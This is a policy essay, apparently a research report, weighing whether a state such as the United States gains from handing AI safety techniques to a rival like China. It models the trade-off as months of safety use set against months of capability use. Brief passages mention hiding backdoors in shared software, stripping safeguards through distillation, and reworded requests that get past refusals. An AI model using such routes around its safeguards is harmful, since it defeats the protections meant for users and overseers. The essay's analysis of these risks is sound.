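# The counterfactual value of handing AI safety research to a rival state

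## Why a state might give safety research to a rival, and what it fears

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable or harder to misuse. A state has reason to care about the safety of a rival's systems because a serious failure abroad, such as a laboratory losing control of a system or a model helping someone make a pathogen, may do damage at home. A state that is good at safety research could therefore protect itself by giving some of it to the rival. But some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, so giving those away may strengthen the competitor the state worries about most.

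The main case is the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, but the problem is the same for any pair of rivals. The sender is the state that hands over the research, and the recipient is the rival that receives it. A handover is any deliberate transfer of safety research from sender to recipient, such as a briefing at a diplomatic meeting or engineers helping with the recipient's own systems. Espionage and the recipient's reading of published papers are not handovers, although both affect how much a handover adds.

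*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists some dangers that could call for cooperation. Dangerous biotechnology could spread, an autonomous military system could fail and set off a crisis between states, and AI embedded in important parts of the world economy could cause large-scale accidents.

Rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that states have done so to manage risks that none can manage alone, to make each side's military more predictable to the other through treaties, and to share the expense of projects too big for one country, such as the International Space Station. They also describe cases closer to a handover, in which the leader in a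 technology gives part of it away out of self-interest, as the United States did in the early 1960s with basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons. In AI, they write, a state could share a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing it lowers the overall risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information. This condition is hard to meet because of how safety techniques work.

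### How one technique can serve both safety and capability

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a document plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions, reason, and refuse requests it ought to decline. Much safety work happens in post-training, as does much work that makes a model worth paying for.

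The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The developer can use the same procedure to make the model safer or better at programming by changing only what the raters reward, such as refusing to give a recipe for nerve gas or writing code that works.

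A technique's safety use is making AI systems safer, and its capability use is making them more capable. A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that is a side effect of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues call such gains "capability externalities" and give RLHF as an example.

### Three forms of spillover

The RAND commentary distinguishes three ways safety research can help a rival build stronger systems. They differ in how much the rival must do before it benefits.

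With direct dual use, the rival has to do very little, because the technique already serves both purposes. RLHF is again the example. Bucknall and colleagues call it dual use because it improves performance along with safety. RAND's example is about values. A developer can use RLHF to make a model respect freedom and equality, or to make it follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. This is a real worry, but it is a weaker reason to call RLHF dual use. It is not quite a worry about capability, since repeating party doctrine doesn't make a model more powerful.

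A government might well want its rival to have good evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or is inclined to do. But with some work, the rival could turn an evaluation into training material. For example, an evaluation of how well a system can help with offensive cyber operations contains tasks and a way of scoring them. A developer who has both can let a model attempt the tasks repeatedly and reinforce whatever scores well.

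Bucknall and colleagues add two more ways evaluations can leak capability. First, testers who want to know the most a system can do need methods for drawing out its best performance, and those methods are useful to anyone. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" is valuable to evaluators, but it also substantially improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Second, a developer who wants a system to have a dangerous skill can use a good test of that skill to measure progress towards it.

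The last form is insight, where a safety discovery gives someone an idea for a better system. RAND's example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of a neural network. Researchers pursue it largely because they hope to provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to the commentary, their discoveries have in a few cases also inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made those systems more efficient. The changes didn't make the systems safer, but they did make them easier to build for developers with fewer resources, including Chinese developers who face American export controls on advanced chips. Such cases are few, and the recipient needs able researchers to turn an insight into a better design. But a sender can do little to prevent this kind of spillover, because it is much harder to remove the ideas readers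 will get from a paper than to withhold a set of cyber tasks.

RAND also raises a concern outside the definition of spillover, that safety research could work as intended and still lead the recipient to take more risks. If the research makes a recipient's systems more dependable, the recipient may use them where it would not have risked them before, including in its armed forces, much as brakes and seatbelts let people drive faster. Systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable could then spark a crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond the recipient's borders.

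For these reasons the commentary leans towards cooperation on non-technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, agreed "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and incident reporting. It suggests that the United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when the commentary was published required some form of it.

### Four risks of working with a rival

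A state that gives safety research to a rival has more to fear than the rival's gain in capability. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks to states that cooperate with rivals on technical safety research, and say the list may not be complete.

- The work may advance the global frontier. Improvements in safety can go together with improvements in capability, or can make a system fit for uses it was not fit for before. A state that would rather be the only one to enjoy such gains will hesitate to produce them jointly. In some cases, the paper notes, this is a reason not to do the research at all, even alone.
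- The work may advance the rival relative to the leader. The rival can apply the results to its own strategic systems, or can benefit from knowledge and resources that the leader provided for the sake of the project.
- The work may expose sensitive information about other technologies. To estimate what an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would want to explain it to a rival.
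- The work may give openings for harmful acts. A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software, or misuse computing power that the other side supplied for safety experiments.

How serious these risks are depends on the subject. The paper covers four areas of technical work and judges verification mechanisms and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and protocols are written procedures and best practices. The paper does not advise against cooperating on the two harder areas.

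Bucknall and colleagues think that writing protocols together would do little to advance a rival, provided that the two sides keep to matters they both already understand. They say something similar about verification, where the parties can restrict what they check to information that all of them have. In both cases the risk is low because the rival learns little new, and the same reasoning can apply to sharing a safety technique.

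### The counterfactual argument

The argument is that a capability spillover counts against a handover only to the extent that the recipient would otherwise have lacked the technique or acquired it later. If the recipient already has the technique, or would soon have found it in published work or in its own laboratories, the sender loses little or no relative capability by handing it over.

The counterfactual argument bears mainly on the second of the four risks, the advancement of the rival relative to the leader, because that risk is defined by the difference the handover makes. It is much less relevant to the other three. Whether joint research advances the global frontier depends on whether the research would have happened at all, not on who would have had access to it. A rival's AI researchers would not work out the details of a country's power grid or data centres for themselves in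 a year or two. And without cooperation, there would be no shared software in which to hide a backdoor. A sender could accept the counterfactual argument in full and still refuse a particular handover because of any of these three risks.

Spillover can still be harmful even if this argument is right. RAND considers a version of it, that China's skilled researchers will make most of the same discoveries sooner or later, and answers that a lead of even a few months could be important. We therefore need to estimate how long withholding the research would delay the rival.

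### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

Official contact on AI between the United States and China has been limited. Bucknall and colleagues record a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that a summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new round of talks on AI safety. The former American officials in the article valued such talks for what Washington could learn about Chinese AI, including its weaknesses.

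In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither passage mentions joint research. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the broadcaster VOA, reports that experts did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation and thought a system for notifying each other of incidents more likely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that for such a system, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two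 would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the nearest thing to technical safety work that came up.

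Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI's security risks, and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anybody would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI, but it appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

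The two countries were still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

So technical safety work is at most peripheral to these talks. An exchange of testing practices would be a handover in the broad sense, under evaluations, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rivals. How much it helped the other side build stronger models would depend largely on what the testers shared. An account of when a laboratory tests its models and who has to approve a release would reveal almost nothing that makes a model stronger. A method for drawing out a model's best performance, or a set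 of scored hacking tasks, could directly help the other side's developers, unless they already had something as good.

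## The comparison with and without the handover

An earlier version of the counterfactual argument appears in the debate over whether AI researchers should publish work that criminals or hostile governments could misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls the central idea "counterfactual possession". An attacker has counterfactual possession of knowledge he would get even if it were not published. The more likely this is, the less harm publication does.

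The debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that holding the model back was therefore futile. But the students were working from what OpenAI had already published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a range of people may be able to rebuild a model from a research paper, while very few outside the field could have had the ideas in the paper, so showing that someone could copy the work doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

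An attacker might discover the knowledge himself anyway, get it from other attackers, or read it in another research group's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the possibility that others will publish, and even the existence of similar published work. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects another group to do so soon, that expectation comes true only because they all acted on it.

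This advice seems only partly right for a government considering a handover. A government can't withdraw papers that are already public or stop laboratories in other countries from publishing, so the baseline (what the recipient would have, and when, without the handover) should include both kinds of publication. But it shouldn't include publications that the government could reasonably prevent. Otherwise an agency could justify a handover by pointing to a company's plan to publish, while the company justified publishing by pointing to the handover.

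### Attackers, defenders and rivals

Knowledge helps an attacker only if he can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this ability "absorption and application capacity". The attacker has to come across the research and understand it, and he may need a lot of money or further knowledge to use it. How much the research helps him also depends on how easily he can turn defensive knowledge to attack. For example, the design of a system that detects fakes can help someone make fakes that escape detection.

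The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what researchers publish. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had may help even very capable actors. Code mostly helps less capable actors, since more capable ones could write it themselves from the paper. A trained model is most useful to people who can't afford the computing power to train their own.

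Under the framework, the benefit to defenders likewise depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It also depends on how many more people would start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users over the internet. But when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no company can fix with an update. Partly for this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would on balance harm security in a significant fraction of cases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later applied the framework to the public release of whole models and also tentatively suggested that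 openness helps attackers more than defenders.

A rival state doesn't fit this scheme very well. Shevlane and Dafoe consider intentional misuse, in which attackers and defenders are different people, and knowledge is harmful in the attackers' hands and useful in the defenders'. A rival state is both a threat and a beneficiary. The United States would prefer China's models to be less capable, but it would also prefer Chinese laboratories not to lose control of them, and a single technique can affect both capability and control. So the sender can't count everything the recipient gains as a loss.

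Shevlane and Dafoe come closer to this case in an appendix on unintended harm, where they discuss people who use a technology carelessly, such as staff at a biology laboratory with poor safety standards. A key remedy is to fix the technology itself, and it can help if the careless users know how to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe only sketch this idea, though, and they set aside the effects of proliferation on military stability, which are a large part of what a state fears from a stronger rival.

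The counterfactual argument is also easier to apply to a handover than to a publication. A publication reaches everyone, so Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, such as states that may employ excellent researchers of their own. Many other attackers have less talent and computing power. A handover has one intended recipient, so mostly that recipient's abilities matter.

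### "Sooner or later"

RAND answers the claim that China's researchers would find most techniques "sooner or later" by pointing to the value of a few months' lead, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This is a good answer, since a capable recipient would get nearly any technique eventually and the sender needs to know how long that would take. But the commentary does not apply the claim to the benefits of a handover. If China's researchers would find most safety techniques on their own, they would also find the ones that make Chinese systems safer, and an American handover would then protect Americans less than it seems to.

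Bucknall and colleagues reason similarly about shared software for safety research. Such software could also speed up capabilities work, but they think it might add very little because so much AI research software already exists and the amount is growing.

American export-control law has a counterfactual test called foreign availability. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau can assess whether buyers can get a controlled item from other countries. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that they can, the government lifts the national security control on the item or approves the licence in question, unless the President overrides the finding or there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. To meet the criteria in § 768.6, the item must actually be available from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

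Quantity matters less for a technique, since anyone who knows it can use it as often as they like. Comparable quality matters a great deal, because a recipient with a crude version may still gain months from a good one. But the export test can't settle whether a handover is worthwhile, because it treats a technique as either available or not and was designed for sales of goods, where the government isn't hoping that the buyer will become safer.

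### Months gained

The comparison is between a future in which the sender hands over the technique and one in which the recipient has only what it can read, buy, steal or discover. Each future has a date on which the recipient first uses the technique to make its systems safer and a date on which it first uses it to make them more capable. The months gained are how much earlier each date comes with the handover. We write Ms for the months gained in safety use and Mc for those gained in capability use.

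Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to train its models to refuse requests for help with pathogens. It would start in March with American help, but in December if it had to work out a reliable method alone, so Ms is 9. If it has already been using the same kind of training for a year to make its models better at programming, and the American version is no better for that purpose, Mc is 0.

The comparison uses the dates when the recipient would start using the technique, because a technique has no effect until it is used. If the recipient would need eight months to get the technique working after a handover and ten months to develop it alone, the handover saves it two months. A recipient too inexperienced to get the technique working would gain nothing, and neither would one that already had it.

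When the recipient would never have had the technique without the handover, the months gained run from the date it starts using the technique to the end of the period the sender is considering. The choice of period can make a large difference, and the sender should use the same period for benefits and costs.

The value of the handover to the sender is then

V = b × Ms − c × Mc − k

where b is what a month of safety use is worth to the sender, c is what a month of capability use costs it, and k is the cost of whatever the handover reveals about the sender's own systems. The handover is worthwhile if V is positive. The units are arbitrary, provided that b, c and k are all in the same ones. Doubling all three doubles V but can't change its sign.

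The value b depends on what could go wrong in the recipient's systems and how much of the damage would reach the sender. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. If a technique made losing control even slightly less likely, b could be large. But b can also be negative if safer systems lead the recipient to take more risks. According to RAND, American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons partly because they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep the weapons at higher readiness and so raise the overall risk.

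The cost c reflects the sender's interest in staying ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that as the gap between the two countries narrows, China becomes more likely to be able to use its AI to hold the United States at risk, and more of the economic gains will go to Chinese companies. The formula assumes some value for a month of lead, which is hard to estimate and depends on how close the recipient already is.

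The last term, k, doesn't depend on months. Explaining a safeguard may show the recipient how to get past it. Bucknall and colleagues describe a related problem with data centre inspections, where visitors who come to confirm how much computing power is there could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities. Even brilliant researchers in the recipient state would not have learned about weaknesses like these by doing AI research at home.

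### When both uses come forward together

Suppose that the handover brings safety use and capability use forward by the same number of months, M. The formula becomes

V = (b − c) × M − k

If k is zero and a month of capability use does the sender more harm than a month of safety use does good, V is negative for any M above zero. If a journal is going to publish the technique in two months, and the recipient would otherwise have waited thirty, the sender's loss is a fifteenth of what it would have been without the publication, but V is still negative. If the recipient already has both uses, M is zero and, with k also at zero, the handover has no effect.

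Availability elsewhere reduces the harm and the benefit of sharing the technique by the same proportion, so it does not change which is larger. By itself, it is only a reason to care less about whether the technique is shared. It sounds like a reason to share because people who say "they would have had it anyway" usually have only the harm in mind.

When k is above zero, availability elsewhere can turn the sender's net gain from the handover into a net loss, but not the reverse. Suppose b exceeds c by 3 and k is 12. The sender gains on balance if the handover brings both uses forward by more than four months. If the recipient's other sources improve until the handover would save it only three months, the sender loses 3 on balance, because the benefit falls to 9 while the loss from explaining its own systems stays at 12.

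The counterfactual argument favours a handover only when the two uses come forward by different amounts. With k at zero and some gain in both uses, V is positive if

Ms / Mc > c / b

If a month of capability use does two and a half times as much harm as a month of safety use does good, the handover has to bring safety use forward by more than two and a half times as many months as it brings capability use forward. The case for a handover is clearest when the recipient would have had the capability use anyway but not the safety use. Mc is then zero, and the sender gains b × Ms, less k. If the sender values a month of safety use above the harm from a month of capability use, and k is small, it can justify a handover that brings both forward by the same number of months.

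A recipient could have one use of a technique and lack the other, and this is more likely if customers pay for only one of them. A company has an obvious reason to use RLHF to make its model write better code. It has less reason to spend months finding out which cleverly worded requests for nerve gas recipes get past the model's refusals and how to train the model to resist them. A sender could hand over what it had learned about those requests, which is needed for the safety use but mostly not for programming.

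The sender should therefore make this comparison for the specific research it would hand over. "RLHF" is too broad a category, because a recipient may have had the general method for years and still gain a lot from a set of findings about refusals. Or the recipient may already have everything it needs but have no interest in using it, in which case more research would not lead it to use the work for safety any sooner.

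### An illustrative example

Nobody has measured b, c or k, so the values here are illustrative. Let b be 2, c be 5 and k be 0, which means the sender minds a month of capability use more than it values a month of safety use.

If the handover brings both uses forward by two months, V is 2 × 2 − 5 × 2, or −6. The sender does better to keep the technique, even though the recipient would have had it very soon anyway. If the handover instead brings safety use forward by twelve months and does not change the timing of capability use, V is 2 × 12, or +24.

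A real sender would seldom know which case it was in. Suppose it is sure that the recipient would gain twelve months of safety use but is unsure about the capability use. With probability p, the recipient already has the capability use and gains nothing there. Otherwise it gains ten months, which cost the sender 50. On average,

V = 24 − 50 × (1 − p)

V is zero when 1 − p is 24/50, so the break-even value of p is 0.52. The sender should hand over the technique if it thinks the probability that the recipient already has the capability use is higher than 0.52. V is +19 at p = 0.9 and −16 at p = 0.2.

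On these numbers, the sender therefore needs only slightly better than even odds that the recipient has the capability use. But the threshold is very sensitive to the numbers.

| Change to the example | V | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 − 50 × (1 − p) | 0.52 |
| Six months of safety use gained, not twelve | 12 − 50 × (1 − p) | 0.76 |
| A month of capability use costs 10, not 5 | 24 − 100 × (1 − p) | 0.76 |
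| The handover reveals something that costs the sender 10 | 14 − 50 × (1 − p) | 0.72 |
| A recipient without the capability use gains five months of it, not ten | 24 − 25 × (1 − p) | 0.04 |

In the bottom row, a recipient that lacks the capability use would develop it within five months anyway, so the sender can go ahead even when it is almost sure that the recipient doesn't have it yet. A good estimate of how fast the recipient would develop it may therefore be more useful than a good estimate of what the recipient has today, and a sender that misjudges the rival's progress can get the sign of V wrong.

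The example also overstates the case for the handover, because it assumes that the recipient gains twelve months of safety use whether or not it already has the capability use. A laboratory that has used a technique for a year to improve its models' programming has most of what it needs to use it for safety, and might get to that use sooner on its own. Suppose such a laboratory gains only six months of safety use, while one that is new to the technique still gains twelve. Then V is +12 in the favourable case and 24 − 50, or −26, in the unfavourable one, and the break-even probability rises from 0.52 to about 0.68.

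If having the capability use meant having the safety use as well, V would be zero in the favourable case and −26 in the other, and no probability would make the handover worthwhile. The handover can be worthwhile only if a recipient can have the capability use without the safety use. Evidence that a recipient is good at post-training suggests that a handover would do the sender little harm, but it may also mean that the handover would achieve little.

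### An earlier version of the threshold

The idea of releasing information once an adversary is likely enough to know it already is older than the debate about AI. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) studied when a government should publish information that might help terrorists. In their model, publishing a site's weakness makes terrorists more likely to know about the site, but it also helps people defend it. For each site, the government publishes only if the chance that terrorists already know about it is above a threshold. The threshold is lower when publication would improve the defences a lot, just as the break-even probability falls when Ms rises.

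They also suggest estimating what the adversary knows by checking whether someone could casually observe the weakness or find it with an internet search. Anybody can see that trains carry volatile chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol. If airport swabs missed a certain class of explosives, discovering that would take serious research, and the government should not publish the standards for those detection systems. A sender could check in the same way whether a safety technique is already public.

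The parallel is limited because the benefit of a handover has to come through the rival itself, which must choose to use what it receives. Shapiro and Siegel expect publication to do good through many other people, such as the site's owners and outside scientists. They can treat the adversary's knowledge as purely harmful, since terrorists who learn of a weak site do not defend it.

### What the formula leaves out

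The formula gives every month the same value, which is probably wrong. RAND's remark that a lead would matter more if progress sped up implies that c may rise over time. Suppose that in the example c is 5 for the first five of the ten months and 10 for the rest. The loss from the capability use is then 75 rather than 50, and the break-even probability rises from 0.52 to 0.68. The value of safety use could rise as well, since losing control of a stronger system would do more damage. A careful sender would estimate a value for each month and add them up instead of multiplying by a constant.

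Third parties may learn the technique too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, notes that sharing information with more actors makes a leak more likely. The recipient could also pass the technique on deliberately, or its companies could publish it. A third state may lack a technique that the recipient has had for years, so a handover that barely helps the recipient could still help that state a lot. That could be good or bad for the sender. To include this effect, the sender would have to add terms for every other likely user, each with its own months and values of b and c.

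The formula also leaves out the work that the recipient saves. If its researchers would have spent two months developing the technique, they can now spend those months on something else. Shapiro and Siegel describe the same effect in defence, where information that makes one site cheaper to protect frees money to protect the others. The saving is probably small if one team would have done the work, but a large programme of engineering help could free many people.

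Handovers can also interact. Two techniques that are each of little use to the recipient might be valuable together, and a sender that judged them one at a time would approve both. Shapiro and Siegel face a similar problem when there are several possible targets, because better defences at one may send attackers to another that the government values more. Even without interactions, small losses add up, so ten handovers with a loss of 6 each leave the sender 60 worse off. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to researchers, to think about a policy for the whole field, is therefore also good advice for a government considering a series of handovers.

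Finally, the sender may benefit in ways unrelated to the technique. RAND thinks a history of contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of one hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that when rivals share infrastructure, each can more easily notice if the other is making rapid progress on it. A sender could reasonably accept a slightly negative V for benefits like these. But it might get much of the benefit of contact from the non-technical talks that RAND prefers, without handing over a technique.

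## What the recipient can already learn from open sources

A rival can still need months of work to use a safety technique that is already public. People who say the rival would have had the technique anyway often mean that it is public, but a technique can be available at several levels. At the lowest level, the recipient knows only the idea. At the next, it has a recipe that gives the steps and the main choices. At the third, it has working code that carries out the steps, but it still has to fit the code to its own models and data. At the highest, it has help from people who have made the technique work before and can tell why it is failing now.

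Constitutional AI, which researchers at the American company Anthropic described in a 2022 paper, is a useful example. A language model can judge its own answers against a written list of principles, so the developer needs fewer human raters. The paper sets out the steps, starting with the model answering harmful requests, criticising each answer using one of the principles and rewriting it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices replace human preferences about harm in a version of RLHF. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published code for the method in February 2024, but the experience of Anthropic's own engineers is not public.

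The months in this table are only illustrative. They assume that a laboratory with experienced help would have the method working in one month.

| What the recipient already has | In the case of constitutional AI | Months until it works | Months saved by sending engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | A model can judge its own answers against principles | 9 | 8 |
| A recipe | The steps in the 2022 paper | 5 | 4 |
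| Working code | Hugging Face's code | 3 | 2 |
| Experienced help | Engineers who have trained models this way | 1 | 0 |

If the instructions for a technique are public, a briefing that repeats them saves the recipient no time, while a visit from engineers saves four months, even though both would hand over the same technique.

### Papers and technical reports

Research papers mostly convey ideas and recipes. Developers also publish technical reports with new models, and some are very detailed. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it began post-training with 1.5 million examples, went through them twice, and used an earlier model to write many of them. The report also compares versions of the company's models with and without particular design choices, which saves readers some experiments. But it doesn't include the examples themselves or give values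 for ε and β, two settings in its reinforcement learning formula.

The report also describes how a Chinese laboratory used an American safety method. In mathematics and programming, DeepSeek could often reward the model by rule, for instance by running its code against test cases. No such rule can score advice or a short story, so for these more general cases DeepSeek used constitutional AI, citing Anthropic's paper, with the model's own votes on answers as the feedback. According to DeepSeek's report, the method improved alignment and produced better results in subjective evaluations, where somebody has to judge how good an answer is.

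"Alignment" here seems to mean giving people the kind of answers they want. DeepSeek does not claim in this passage that the method made the model better at refusing dangerous requests. The case is good evidence that a published safety method can enter a rival's post-training without a handover, but it is stronger evidence of capability use than of safety use. At least for DeepSeek, a handover of the basic method could no longer have added any months of capability use by December 2024, though it might still have added months of safety use. The case also doesn't show how quickly DeepSeek took up the method, since it may have started long before it published the report, or whether it would have thought of something similar without Anthropic's paper.

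Methods also travel from China to the United States. DeepSeek trained V3 with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which its researchers had published earlier in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The developer then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of four answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. An older method uses a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power. In 2025 the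 American chip company Nvidia used it to train reasoning models, and so did the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

Bucknall and colleagues give an earlier example, the "deep residual nets" that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced in 2015. These greatly advanced the field, although an American company owned the laboratory. On RLHF itself, The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* reports that an unnamed researcher at a leading American laboratory told students that many of the most exciting new RLHF papers came from China. One conversation in a student paper is weak evidence, but GRPO alone shows that some of the methods an American government might think of withholding are partly Chinese work.

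### Released weights and code

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and train it further. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned mostly to models whose weights Meta had released, according to the journalist Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Within a year, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models that ranked among the best in the world.

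Weights let the recipient use a trained model without knowing how the developer trained it. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, a large Singapore bank has built around 30 internal tools with open models, including ones from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The bank can summarise documents and write code with these models, but that doesn't mean it could train one.

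A downloaded model's refusal behavior is stored in its weights, so the recipient can test it, study what happens inside the network when the model refuses, and train it away. But the weights don't contain the requests the developer used to teach refusal, or the separate filters the developer may run around its commercial version.

Code gives more detail about procedure. Public software libraries implement RLHF and GRPO, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even when a publication comes without code, other people often do the work that makes it easier to apply. Hugging Face did this for constitutional AI. A sender's assessment of what is available when a paper appears may therefore be out of date a year later. Still, code that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one, and users usually have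 to find or make most of the data themselves.

### The outputs of commercial models

A recipient can also learn from a model without access to its weights or code. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

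Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, mainly to copy their skill at reasoning, programming and using tools. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to members of a congressional committee the same month about what it believed were continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distill its models. In April a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

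The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and claimed that it had significantly shortened their development times. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

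DeepSeek had stated in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. This doesn't really contradict the American agencies, because a developer can distil another company's model during post-training, after the base model has been trained. Web pages can also contain text that other models wrote.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress would look less like a failure of those controls if people knew how much of it came from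 American models.

Distillation at any scale shows the recipient what a good answer looks like, but not how the original developer trained a model to produce it. According to Defense One, the White House memorandum acknowledges that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

The safeguards may not transfer either. Anthropic thinks that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep them, and the White House memorandum warns that distillers can deliberately remove them, as ASIS International reports. Both claims come from interested parties and neither is supported by a measurement, but there is reason to expect some loss. A laboratory that asks another company's model only for programming answers will collect very few refusals. It could also ask dangerous questions and train on the refusals, but it would still lack the original developer's filters and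 record of the tricks that had defeated earlier versions.

A recipient that distils therefore probably gains more capability than safety. A later handover would then add little capability but might still add a good deal of safety, and the counterfactual argument works best in this case. However, the baseline should leave out what the sender could reasonably prevent, and the United States is trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic is developing ways to detect it and make it less useful, and in July 2026 Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that did it covertly on an industrial scale. If these measures work, Chinese laboratories will lose a source of capability, and a handover that once looked harmless may give them capability they could no longer get by distilling.

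### What written sources leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that written descriptions leave out and that people pick up through practice or contact. In the best-known study of it, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had one, and even then some contacts left out things they did not realise were important.

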